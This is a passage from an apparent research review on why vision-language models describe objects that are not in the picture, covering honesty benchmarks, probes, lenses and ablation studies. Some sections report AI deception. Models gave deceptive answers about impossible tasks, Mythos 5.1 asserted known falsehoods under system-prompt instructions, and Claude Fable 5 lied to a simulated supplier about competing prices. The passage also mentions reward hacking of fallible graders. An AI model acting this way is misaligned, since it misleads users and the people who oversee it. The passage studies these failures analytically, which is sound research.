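| The model registers a bare desk, but its answers follow the wording of the question | yes | no | no |
| The model denies that there is a giraffe and would deny it even if there were one | no | yes | no |
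| The model correctly answers "no lamp" to a direct question, but adds a lamp when asked for a vivid description | yes | no | yes |

Only the last case looks like a lie, and it fails the consistency test. But liars often give inconsistent answers, so a test for lying can't require consistency everywhere. It has to establish the model's belief in a setting where the model has no reason to mislead, then compare that answer with its answers elsewhere. Even then, the vivid description might be closer to fiction than to a lie if the model treated the request as an invitation to invent.

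### What developers count as dishonest

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's actions or its internal reasoning, which is the text it writes before answering. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting this. Some coding tasks had an obstacle such as missing network access, some web tools returned errors, and some questions referred to an image that was not there. In the tests that followed, 17% of the model's responses to the coding tasks were deceptive, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3. With broken browsing tools, the figures were 11% and 61%.

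The definition mentions neither belief nor intent, which makes it easier to apply. A mirage may or may not meet it. If a model's reasoning includes a statement that the image is missing and its answer describes the image anyway, the answer is clearly deceptive. If the reasoning also treats the image as present, the answer is consistent with it and is deceptive only if describing an image amounts to claiming to have looked at one.

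The definition also assumes that the reasoning text is a good record of how the model reached its answer, which may become harder to assume. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ranks Mythos 5.1 among the best of the models the company has tested at controlling what their reasoning text contains.

Anthropic has also used a test that doesn't need the reasoning text. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes how testers ask directly whether an invented concept, theory or piece of research exists, and also ask a question that assumes it does, such as how people usually apply it. If the model denies that it exists when asked directly but accepts the premise of the other question, Anthropic counts this as dishonest, on the grounds that the model is saying what the user seems to want rather than what it believes.

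In April, Anthropic used the word only "for the purposes of this evaluation". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, drops that qualification and describes the model as "accepting something it knows to be false".

It is hard to justify calling a false description dishonest just because the model's answers are inconsistent. Many people who know that the ark was Noah's will answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on board. They have the knowledge, but the question doesn't prompt them to use it. A model looking at an image could likewise represent that there is no lamp when asked "Is there a lamp on the desk?" but not when asked "What colour is the lamp on the desk?"

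The June score is the share of false premises that a model rejects under both wordings, so it also mixes inconsistency with ignorance. Suppose a model rejects 70 of 100 premises under both wordings, rejects 20 only when asked directly, and accepts 10 under both. Its honesty rate is 70%, but only 20 of the 30 failures are inconsistent. The other 10 may reflect a lack of knowledge that the thing is invented.

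The two companies also classify missing images differently. OpenAI includes them in its deception tests. Anthropic's June classification treats a reply about an attachment that was never provided as a failure of self-awareness, and factual errors as a problem of calibration. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 invented missing context more often than several earlier models. It connects this with the model's greater tendency to attempt an answer, which also led it to answer more factual questions correctly. That explanation is about how readily the model answers and doesn't involve lying.

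Some tests come closer to establishing what a model believes. MASK, a text-only benchmark, first elicits a model's belief, then checks whether the model contradicts it under pressure from a user or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In the September results, Mythos 5.1 contradicted itself more often than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Following system prompt instructions, it wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Anthropic found that the model recognised in its reasoning that these claims were false but went along with them, partly because it judged that they would cause little harm. This is good evidence that the model asserted something it believed was false. It is less clear that the model intended to deceive, because it was following instructions and may have treated the task as role-play.

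The outside tester Andon Labs found an example with a clearer purpose when it had Claude Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business. According to Anthropic, the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices. The model often reasoned that it was in a simulation, which complicates any moral judgement, but the tactic works only if the supplier believes the claim.

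A model that describes a nonexistent bench in a caption normally gains nothing from being believed, though training could change that. OpenAI warns that reinforcement learning can reward a model for tricking a fallible grader even when the model's reasoning indicates uncertainty. If the people or models comparing captions prefer detail and don't check the photograph carefully, preference training could reward the bench because they believe it is there. The model might learn a general habit of adding plausible detail without ever representing that the bench is absent.

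### Unanswerable questions about images

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, built a large honesty test for images. It contains 12,158 questions about 2,334 pictures, and none of the questions has an answer that the picture can support. They fall into four types:

- 3,122 need information from outside the picture, such as why some elephants have gathered by the water.
- 2,623 rest on a false premise, such as a blizzard in a scene without snow.
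- 3,983 ask for a subjective or philosophical judgement.
- 2,430 are too vague, for example because they mention "the thing" without making clear which thing.

The researchers had several models write candidate questions, then gave these to five strong models and kept only the questions that at least three tried to answer. Another model graded the replies. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined outright or expressed uncertainty without giving a definite answer. In a sample that people also graded, the human and automatic grades agreed 91% of the time.

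On average, the 28 models tested refused 21.3% of the questions. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision-Instruct refused the most, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B-Preview the least, at 7.4%, although they are similar in size. Phi-3.5-Vision, with only 4.2 billion parameters, refused 30%.

These figures don't estimate how often models refuse unanswerable questions in general, because the researchers removed the questions that strong models handled well. The definition of honesty is a bigger problem. About a third of the questions ask for subjective judgements, and a model that offers an opinion on whether a scene evokes the connectedness of living things has not said anything it believes to be false. Most models rarely refused such questions, which lowers the average. Since no question in the set is answerable, a model that refused everything would get a perfect honesty score.

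Zhu and colleagues distinguish self-knowledge (recognising the limits of what one knows) from self-expression (faithfully conveying what one knows). Refusal rates mainly test whether a model recognises those limits and abstains. Lying is a failure of self-expression. To detect it, the researchers would also have needed evidence of what each model perceived in the picture.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They degraded 250 pictures, which came with 1,000 questions, and compared the replies of five models. Adding random noise generally made the models refuse less often. Lowering the contrast, which darkened the pictures, had mixed effects. They suggest that a noisy picture keeps enough visible patterns to give a false impression of understanding.

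If so, these models had a poor sense of what they could make out. Mazor thinks people need this knowledge before they can infer that something is absent. For the false premises, another possible explanation is that noise hides the details that show there is no snow, so the model has less reason to reject the question. Neither explanation requires the model to know that its answer is false.

The researchers also used DPO to train some models to refuse. They paired honest replies from GPT-4o and o1 with dishonest replies from the models under test, and added an equal amount of ordinary preference data to discourage excessive refusal. InternVL2.5-8B's refusal rate rose from 13.1% to 96.9%. Its score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell only from 53.2% to 52.6%, so it had not begun to refuse everything. But because every question in the honesty test calls for a refusal,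 we can't tell from this result whether the model learned to check the picture or to recognise the style of such questions.

### What each diagnosis predicts

We should expect different things depending on why a model reports a lamp that isn't there. Misperception and confabulation are both failures of perception. In misperception the model registers something misleading, and in confabulation it registers too little. If we call the report bullshit, the part of that claim we can test is that the model is indifferent to whether the report is true.

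| Why the model reports a lamp on a bare desk | Internal states | Effect of rewording the question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | resemble those for a real lamp | little change | about as high as for a real lamp |
| Confabulation | little sign either way | the answer follows what the wording or setting suggests | high, even if a door hides the desk |
| Indifference to the image | may represent the absence, but the answer doesn't depend on it | the answer follows the wording or setting | unrelated to what the picture shows |
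| Poor calibration | some weak or mixed evidence of a lamp | the answer may flip easily | higher than the model's record justifies |
| Dishonesty | represent the absence and guide other answers | "no" to a neutral question, "yes" where a false answer brings some advantage | high in the false claim, but low when a neutral question asks about the same claim |

Rewording the question can't identify dishonesty on its own, because a confabulating or indifferent model may also change its answer. Reading the model's internal states would help to rule out confabulation if they clearly represent the absence of what it described. To separate indifference from dishonesty, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether the model's answers to neutral questions change too.

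## Reading internal states for an object's presence or absence

Researchers examine the vectors a model computes on the way to an answer, mainly with linear probes and the logit lens, because the answer alone can't show whether the model registered that a desk was bare. Most of this work concerns LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, so claims that current models behave the same way need separate evidence.

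### How a linear probe works

A researcher who wanted a probe for lamps would take four steps:

1. Collect several thousand photographs, half of them with a lamp, and label each one.
2. Run the model on every photograph with the same question and record a vector $h$ at a chosen layer, either from one position or averaged over many.
3. Find weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make the score $s = w^\top h + b$ positive for photographs with a lamp and negative for the rest.
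4. Check the scores on photographs that played no part in step 3.

The probe leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it can do little processing of its own. If it succeeds on new photographs, the vector already contained the information in a fairly explicit form. The probe may still rely on something that often appears with lamps, such as desks or indoor scenes.

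A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two probes trained on the same vectors, taken from the position where a model is about to answer which of two objects is closer. The probe for the closer object did little better than chance on one set of images. The probe for the letter of the correct option reached 91.3% in a Qwen model, so the vectors held the answer, but in a form that the first probe was not built to find.

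A probe may distinguish desks with lamps from bare desks using only the signal that a lamp is present. If a vector has one entry for evidence that a lamp is present and another for evidence that the desk has no lamp, a probe that reads either entry alone would separate the two kinds of desk perfectly.

| Photograph | Presence entry $p$ | Absence entry $a$ | Score of a probe that uses $p - 0.5$ | Score of a probe that uses $0.5 - a$ |
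|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on the desk | 1 | 0 | +0.5 (lamp) | +0.5 (lamp) |
| Bare desk in plain view | 0 | 1 | −0.5 (no lamp) | −0.5 (no lamp) |
| Desk behind an open door | 0 | 0 | −0.5 (no lamp) | +0.5 (lamp) |

Only the hidden desk reveals which entry the probe relies on.

### How the logit lens works

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the output layer to it, as if the model had to choose a word at that point. If $W_U$ is the output layer's table of weights, with one row per word, the lens gives

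$$p^{(\ell)}(\text{word}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

for the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the method for text models in 2020. In a vision-language model, researchers can point it at an image token and see which words that patch of the picture brings up.

Suppose a toy model has a three-word vocabulary and vectors of three numbers. Its output layer has the row (1, 0, 0) for "dog", (0.5, 0.5, 0) for "desk" and (0, 1, 0) for "lamp". If the vector at some image token is (2, 1, −3), the scores are 2 for "dog", 1.5 for "desk" and 1 for "lamp", so "lamp" ranks third. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries, and researchers usually report the rank of the word of interest, where 1 is the top.

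The plain lens assumes that middle layers store information in the same directions as the last layer. The Jacobian lens, which comes from the research behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), drops that assumption. It first multiplies the vector by a matrix $J_\ell$, which describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the model's final vectors, on average over many inputs. The resulting scores show which words a state tends to make more likely, now or later in the text.

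Both lenses are better suited to detecting an object's presence than its absence, because the vocabulary has a word for "lamp" but none for "lampless". If "lamp" ranks poorly at the image tokens, the model may have represented the lamp's absence somewhere the lens doesn't measure, or it may have no information about a lamp, and the rank would be the same either way.

### Why readable information may go unused

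The third entry of the toy vector, −3, has no effect on any word's score because every row of the output layer has a zero in that position. A probe could still read the entry without error. If the entry perfectly recorded whether the desk is bare, the toy model would contain that information, but it would not affect the caption.

Real models show something similar. *CueClash* (2026), a test of spatial judgements, reports that a probe on Qwen3-VL's internal states recovered far more of a scene's layout than the model showed in the map it drew when asked. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found the same kind of gap for diagrams, also in Qwen3-VL. As the depth study says, "decodability does not guarantee a correct answer."

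A probe can't distinguish between several possible causes of the gap. Information at the image tokens may never reach the position where the model chooses its next word. It may reach that position but lie in directions that the later layers don't use. Or it may affect the choice but be outweighed by a stronger influence, such as the language prior.

### Masked dogs and the output layer

The August 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found higher scores for absent objects that often appear with a remote control, also includes a probing experiment. The researchers first took 500 photographs from the MSCOCO training set, covered one object in each with a black rectangle, and asked models whether that object was in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered "yes" for 95.4% of the original photographs, but "no" for only 49.0% of the masked ones. Larger models weren't always more accurate. The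 smallest Qwen2-VL model, with 2 billion parameters, answered correctly for 94.2% of the masked photographs, and the largest, with 72 billion, for 64.2%.

To find where the error arose, the researchers trained probes to detect one kind of object, dogs, from the internal states of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 7,000 photographs, half with a dog, each paired with the question "Is there a dog in the image?" They attached probes to the image encoder, the projector and three layers of the language model, and tested them on 177 photographs in which they had masked the dog.

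Accuracy for the image tokens fell from 100% at the start to 94.92% (168 photographs) in the last layer. The model's own answers were right 80.79% of the time (143 photographs). Li and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the picture well but that the output layer fails to turn this information into words.

There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. Every test photograph lacks a dog, so a probe that always returned "no dog" would have scored 100%. The probe was also trained on equal numbers of photographs with and without dogs, whereas this model tends to answer "yes". The 25-photograph difference between their scores could therefore come from different answer thresholds, without any loss of information.

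The other difficulty is that the probe averages over all the image tokens, but the output layer receives only the vector at the final position. If attention failed to carry the information to that position, the output layer never received it. Probes on the text positions scored above 94.92% in the deeper layers, which makes such a failure less likely, but they too average over many positions.

The experiment suggests that the probe detects absence through the lack of a presence signal. A black rectangle is more like the open door in front of the desk than a bare desk, because it hides a region instead of showing that it is empty. A probe that depended on a specific sign of "no dog here" might well have struggled with such pictures. This one treated nearly all of them like ordinary photographs without dogs, as would a probe that responds only to dog features.

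*NoLan* (2026) supports the first half of Li and colleagues' conclusion with a different test. It ran the image encoder without the language model on POPE questions where LLaVA-1.5 had hallucinated. The encoder still distinguished present objects from absent ones with high accuracy. So the information existed at the first stage in those cases, though again it could be only a poor match between the picture and the object's name.

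Li and colleagues also tried a fix that changes only the output layer, about 2% of a model's parameters. They had each model caption images from its own training data and picked out the phrases that mentioned objects not in the image. They then trained the model to make those phrases less likely, while ordinary training on correct text kept it fluent.

With this repair, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the masked photographs, where the correct answer was "no", rose from 49.0% to 84.2% (from 245 to 421 out of 500). On the other half of the test, the published totals imply that correct "yes" answers fell from 477 to about 410 out of 500. Overall accuracy improved by 11 points, but much of the change came from the model answering "no" more often. The share of captions with a false object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%.

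An output layer can only use differences in its input, so the result shows that this input differs between pictures with and without the object. The original answers already showed this, since the model answered "yes" far more often when the object was visible. A simpler explanation for the caption result could be that training lowered the scores of words for commonly invented objects, regardless of the picture.

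### Neurons that respond to words the picture doesn't support

*Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, September 2025) offers a more promising candidate for a representation of absence. The researchers looked at the words of the question instead of the image tokens. They made 600 pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. Each picture went with two questions, one that fits it and one that fits only the other picture in the pair. For the meadow picture, these were "Is the dog lying in the meadow?" and "Is the dog lying on the bed?"

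LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 95.2% of the questions that fit the image, but only 48.0% of those that didn't. When the question didn't name a place, as in "What is the dog lying on?", it was right 88.6% of the time. Mentioning a bed often misled the model even when it could otherwise say where the dog was.

The researchers then recorded neurons in the model's feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that processes every position separately. For each neuron they collected its activations at words that the picture supports and at words that it doesn't. They sorted the activations into bins and measured how little the two distributions overlap:

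$$S = 1 - \sum_k \sqrt{p_k\, q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of activations in bin $k$ for supported words and $q_k$ the share for unsupported words. A neuron scores 0 if its activations are distributed the same way in both cases, and 1 if the two sets of activations never share a bin. A neuron that is quiet for 80% of supported words and 20% of unsupported ones, and active otherwise, scores 0.2. The researchers tried cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.8, so the neurons they kept separate the two cases more sharply than the one in this example.

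High-scoring neurons were most common in the middle layers and tended to be more active for unsupported words. They probably don't respond to particular words, because a word such as "bed" is supported by one picture in the pair and unsupported by the other. They also became active before the model wrongly answered "yes", so their activity didn't just reflect an upcoming "no". Silencing them made correct "no" answers somewhat rarer, which suggests that the model uses them to some extent.

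Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on these neurons to detect unsupported words. It was right on 97% to 99% of held-out examples, all taken from questions that the model had answered correctly. They then replaced the model's answers with the classifier's, using "no" whenever it flagged a word in the question and "yes" otherwise. Results were mixed on the adversarial POPE questions, which ask about absent objects that usually accompany those in the picture.

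| Model | Correct when the object is present | Correct when it is absent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.7% → 78.2% | 68.8% → 91.5% | 79.8% → 84.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.1% → 78.0% | 79.3% → 89.9% | 82.2% → 84.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.6% → 76.5% | 89.1% → 94.5% | 86.8% → 85.5% |

The detector helped models that answered "yes" too often and slightly hurt Qwen2-VL, which already rejected most absent objects. When the absent objects were chosen at random, it also lowered LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy, from 89.7% to 88.1%. In captioning, the researchers had the model back up and choose another word whenever the detector flagged one. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a false object fell only slightly, from 60.0% to 58.6%, but mPLUG-Owl2's fell from 66.8% to 57.2%.

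These neurons become more active when the object is missing, which we'd expect of a representation of absence but not of a weak presence signal. This also fits the suggestion that a model might represent a missing object only once a question has named it.

But the neurons may respond to a mismatch between word and picture rather than to absence itself. Kim and colleagues also tried questions such as "Is this object used for hanging clothes?" about a picture of an empty hanger. The correct answer is "yes", although the picture shows no clothes. When the detector determined the answers, the three models they tested got 90% to 98% of such questions right, so the detector rarely flagged the missing clothes. Its output seems to reflect either that clothes suit the scene or that the question doesn't claim any are there.

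A mismatch signal would probably also appear when something hides the object, since the picture doesn't support the word then either. The experiment doesn't distinguish a bed that is visibly missing from one that might be behind a wall. The result is therefore some evidence that the model represents absence, and better evidence that it represents a word's lack of visual support.

### The lamp experiment

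In July 2026, soon after Anthropic published its work on the Jacobian lens, a single author tried the lens on LLaVA-1.5-7B and posted the results online. The experiment used 39 images covering 13 object categories. Its headline finding is that the model answered "yes" all 39 times when asked "Is there a lamp in this image?" about pictures with no lamp. It also answered "yes" all 39 times when the object was there, so its answers contained no information about the picture.

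The author then looked at the roughly 576 image tokens and ranked the names of objects among the 32,000 entries in the model's vocabulary.

| Object | Median rank of its name |
|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 |
| Absent and not mentioned | 430 |

A plain logit lens showed the same pattern, with a median rank of about 11 for visible objects and 282 or worse for absent ones. The internal states therefore distinguished visible objects from absent ones, even though the answers didn't.

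Naming the lamp also raised its rank at the image tokens, from 430 to 111. The question could affect those tokens because it came before the image, though it more usually comes after.

The author also measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" at each layer, at the position where it produces its answer. The lean began to grow around layer 13 and peaked around layer 20. The curves for present and absent objects were almost identical, so whatever distinguished the two at the image tokens had little effect on the answer.

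The author then asked forced-choice questions about the same images, such as "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?", and repeated each question with the options reversed. The model gave exactly the right word 75 times out of 78. In two of the other three cases it answered "Dalmatian" instead of "dog", so its only real mistake was calling a phone a car. The author concludes that the model's internal state seems to encode the object's absence, and that the model does not use this information when answering yes-or-no questions.

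The forced choice doesn't support the first part of that conclusion, because a model can answer "a lamp or a dog?" by detecting the dog, without any information about whether there is a lamp. A fairer test would offer two absent objects and the option "neither", or compare pictures of a dog beside a lamp with pictures of a dog alone.

The ranks also don't indicate a representation of absence. At the image tokens of a picture without a lamp, "lamp" has a median rank of 111, ahead of more than 99% of the vocabulary. The experiment therefore finds a presence signal for the lamp that is weaker than the signals for objects in the picture, and the model uses it when answering one question format but not another.

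The run of false answers is unusual for this model. When Kim and colleagues tested it on POPE's randomly chosen absent objects, it correctly answered "no" 88.6% of the time. Li and colleagues found that it answered correctly for 80.79% of the masked dogs. So the model isn't generally unable to use its visual evidence in yes-or-no questions. The unusual order of question and image may explain the difference, though the wording and choice of objects could matter too.

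**Swapping concepts.** The lens assigns each word a direction in the model's internal states, so the author could also swap the amounts of "dog" and "cat" in them. At a dose of 1, which swaps the two exactly, the model was evenly divided between the two animals. It switched fully to the new one at a dose between 1.25 and 1.5. Swapping two words unrelated to the picture had no effect at the same strength.

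After the edit, the model described a Dalmatian on a grassy field as a "cat with black and white spots standing on grass." When "car" was swapped for "plane", the model described a plane in the sky with a white car in front of it, although the picture showed a car park. In a picture of a dog beside a cup, the edit could change the dog without affecting the cup. The edits worked when applied at the image and prompt positions, but editing the caption's own words made the model repeat "cat" endlessly.

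These swaps are better evidence than the ranks do provide that the model uses what the lens reads. But they concern which object is present. The author never strengthened or removed a sign that something was absent, so the swaps don't show whether the model has such a sign.

One person ran the whole experiment, on an old model with 39 images. The author made the code and data public, so the work is easy to repeat, and says much of it confirms earlier findings. It would be interesting to know how large the gap, here 16 versus 111, would be on a larger and more varied set of images.

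### When the false object does leave a trace

In the lamp experiment, the author chose which absent object to ask about. An object that the model invents may be different, since something must have led the model to mention it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* that LLaVA can hold false internal beliefs about what a picture contains.

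They had LLaVA describe MSCOCO photographs and trained a linear probe on its internal states, with vectors from every layer joined together. From the state at any one position, the probe estimated how likely each kind of object was to be in the image. They then applied it to a picture of a skateboarder that contained no benches. The probe gave a high probability of a bench at some of the image tokens, and LLaVA's description then mentioned two benches.

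LLaVA processes the image before it writes the description, so the states at those image tokens could not depend on the description. Something in those states that correlated with the false benches was therefore present before the model wrote anything. Tan and colleagues suggest that the error may have begun when the model processed the image. If so, this was close to misperception, and the internal states carried a false presence signal instead of a representation of absence.

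The probe's labels weaken the argument because they come from LLaVA's own descriptions, not from whether the photographs contain benches. The probe therefore predicts whether LLaVA will mention a bench. If LLaVA tends to add benches to skateparks, the probe would learn that association and give a high probability even if nothing in the picture looked like a bench. The published demonstration is also a single conversation. It shows that the internal states can predict an invented object early, but not that the model believes the bench is there.

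Wang, Yang and colleagues published a larger study of invented objects, *Same Attention, Different Truths*, at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. They tested whether models invent objects when they pay too little attention to the image, as many researchers had supposed. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 MSCOCO photographs and measured how much attention it gave to the image tokens as it named each object.

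Attention to the image was highest in layers 20 to 27, where it was about as strong for invented objects as for real ones. In both cases it was concentrated in particular regions of the image. The amount of attention therefore couldn't explain the invented objects, at least in this model.

The logit lens did reveal a difference. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the image tokens it attended to most gave word fragments such as "suit" and "lug", from "suitcase" and "luggage". When it invented a cell phone, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that didn't yield "phone". The researchers used this difference to build a detector that compares the word the model writes with the words read from the three image tokens it attended to most. The detector had 79% precision and 80% recall, compared with 65% and 72% for a method based on the amount of attention.

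The patch on the ground yields neither "phone" nor anything that amounts to "no phone", so this is again only the lack of a presence signal. The lens might also miss a vague resemblance that a trained probe would pick up, which would reconcile this result with the bench.

Wang and colleagues then covered the most attended regions and had the model describe the picture again. About two thirds of the invented objects disappeared. The researchers attribute these to ambiguous parts of the image, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model called a bowl. The other third remained, and the model's attention moved elsewhere. In these cases the lens often correctly identified a different, real object in the attended region, but the model still named the false one. The researchers attribute these errors to expectations from context, as when a model adds a microwave to a kitchen.

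The first group resembles misperception, and the second resembles confabulation or indifference to the image. The two-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because covering part of a picture can change the whole description, and a bowl might be missing from the new version for reasons unrelated to the ceramic-looking area.

### Evidence from current models

No published study repeats the lamp experiment on a current model with absent objects, but several cover parts of it. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the Jacobian lens to Qwen3-VL-8B and other recent models. They could read the names of objects in the image from the models' internal states and change answers by editing those states. In one example, the model is shown a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital, and they replace Canada with Australia in the states to see whether the answer changes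 from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". This extends the concept swaps to current models and to answers that take more than one step.

Their work also shows why a high rank is weak evidence that a model saw something. They asked 100 questions about pictures and read the correct word's rank just before the model answered. In one case the word was "grind", a skateboarding move. It ranked first with the picture and still ranked ninth with a blank image and no hint in the text, apparently because the question suggested it.

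When Huang and Wang read words from the image tokens, "photo", "image" and similar words came out near the top for almost any picture and pushed the names of objects down the ranking. They therefore subtracted the average state over many ordinary photographs before reading the words. Without such a correction, part of the difference between two words' ranks may have nothing to do with the picture. Huang and Wang didn't test pictures that lacked the named object, so their results concern presence only.

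*Mirage Probes* used linear probes on Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B to predict whether the model's answer to a question about an image would have been much the same without the image. On pairs of near-identical questions about the same image, simple probes were right 72% of the time for Ovis and 61% for Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that compared the two members of each pair did better, at 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen.

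The image encoder unsurprisingly carried no such signal, since both questions in a pair concern the same image. These probes detect something about how the model answers and don't indicate whether a particular object is present.

*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) found that current models still often report an essential part of something as visible after it has been removed from the picture, even when they are given output from a simulated perfect detector showing that the part is missing. The test measured only the models' answers, so it does not show whether they represented the absence internally or simply filled in what is usually there.

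In the closest work to a replication, *CLOSE* (November 2026), Wang and Lai had models describe pictures and then asked the same models, separately, whether each object they had named was in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B rejected between 44% and 62% of the objects they had made up, depending on the model and the set of pictures. For those objects, the lamp experiment's broader point holds in a current model too, because the model had the information needed for a better answer but didn't use it in the caption.

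The share may be somewhat too high for Qwen3-VL. The CHAIR script counted 440 false objects in its captions, but 127 of these were the script's errors, such as taking the colour orange for a fruit. If the model later denies that such a picture contains an orange, it is not correcting itself, because its caption never mentioned the fruit. A "no" to a separate question could also come from a weak presence signal as easily as from a representation of absence.

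The remaining invented objects are more revealing because the model affirmed them twice. A linear probe on the internal states at the moment the model first named each object placed 68% to 82% of these inventions among the 35% of mentions it rated most suspect, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model also affirmed. The probe worked best about halfway through the layers, in Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as well as in the older models.

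Wang and Lai's training method suggests that this probe detects weak visual support for an object. Instead of using labels for true and false objects, they ranked mentions by four signs, including how much the model's state changed when a plain grey image replaced the picture and how uncertain the model was about its next word. Mentions of invented objects tended to depend less on the picture and to come with more uncertainty. A model could show both signs without representing anywhere that the object is missing.

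## Changing internal states to see what causes false descriptions

Probes don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. To find out, researchers change the model's internal states while it runs and check whether its answer changes. The concept swaps in the lamp experiment were one such test.

When a model reports a lamp on a bare desk, changing its internal states can help show whether the visual evidence was missing from those states, was overridden by something stronger, or went unused because little of it reached the position where the model generates its words.

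### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation switches off part of a model, such as a neuron or an attention head (one of the units that carry out attention in parallel within a layer). The simplest way is to set the part's output to zero. But later layers may never have received a zero there in training, so the answer could change just because their input is strange. Mean ablation reduces this risk. If a head produces the vector $H_t$ at position $t$, the researcher replaces it at all $T$ positions with the average,

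$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

The head's output then no longer varies from one word or image patch to the next. If the answer no longer mentions the nonexistent lamp, the head contributed to the error.

Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" is 3 for a photograph with a lamp and −1 for a bare desk. A researcher saves one head's output from the lamp run, inserts it into the bare-desk run, and gets a score of 2. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure the effect as the share of the gap that the patch closes:

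$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{target}}{\text{source} - \text{target}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = 0.75$$

Patching tests whether a part is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation tests whether it is necessary.

Steering adds a vector to an internal state, $h' = h + \alpha v$. The direction $v$ is often the difference between the average states in two sets of cases, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the change. Steering can show whether a direction that a probe reads affects the answer. But a vector that makes the model say "no" to everything will also stop it from reporting lamps that aren't there. Researchers therefore need to check that steering works better than adding a random vector, and better than raising the threshold for answering "yes". Retraining also changes internal states, but much less selectively.

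An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may have another way to reach the answer. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that when attention was blocked between the image tokens and the position that produces the answer, Qwen3-VL-4B could still use visual information that the text positions had already taken up.

### Requests that misstate what the picture shows

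Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, studied how models respond when a user's request misstates what a picture shows. They chose photographs whose objects a model could count correctly when asked directly, then asked it to describe one to five more objects than there were, such as four waterlilies when the picture showed three.

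The models usually gave the true count when there were two to four objects. With more than four, they increasingly went along with the false number, in some cases 80% to 90% of the time. They also made up details to fit. In a picture of two pairs of leggings, Qwen2-VL described a pink pair, a white pair with a small pattern, and a third, plain white pair.

The researchers mean-ablated one attention head at a time and ranked the heads by how often this switched a false count to the true one. They then removed the top heads together. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

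| Model | Heads removed | Repeats the false number | After removing random heads instead | Gives the true number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% → 1.4% | 37.8% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% → 3.2% | 54.6% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% → 10.2% | 58.3% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

The effect is large and specific to these heads, but not every prevented error became a correct answer. The share of Qwen2-VL's answers that gave neither number rose from about 6% to 26%.

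The researchers picked the heads for their effect on counting, so a test on colours is a more independent check. They asked the models to describe, for example, a purple banana when the banana in the image was yellow. Removing the same heads cut the share of answers that accepted the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. For LLaVA-OneVision, 16% of answers named no colour, and these count as successes.

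The models also changed in different ways. In the colour test, Qwen2-VL copied the request's phrasing more often than before but tended to put in the right colour, while LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro copied the phrasing less. In the layer that changed most, LLaVA-OneVision's attention shifted towards the image by 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for Qwen2-VL and 4 for Janus-Pro. LLaVA-OneVision was also the only model whose ordinary counting clearly improved, from 76.9% to 81.2%.

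Removing the chosen sets of heads had small side effects. POPE accuracy changed by at most one point, and scores on MM-Vet, a broader test, changed by less than two. Removing Qwen2-VL's top three heads corrected 67% of its false counts, but removing its top ten corrected only 3%, apparently because this interfered with its ability to write an answer at all.

In most of these cases the models had the visual evidence, because they had counted correctly when asked directly and often did so again once the heads were removed. The evidence may have been weak, though, since the models gave the true count a lower probability above four objects, even under the neutral question. The shift in attention also suggests that the false number made the models use the image less, so they probably overrode some of the evidence and left some of it unused.

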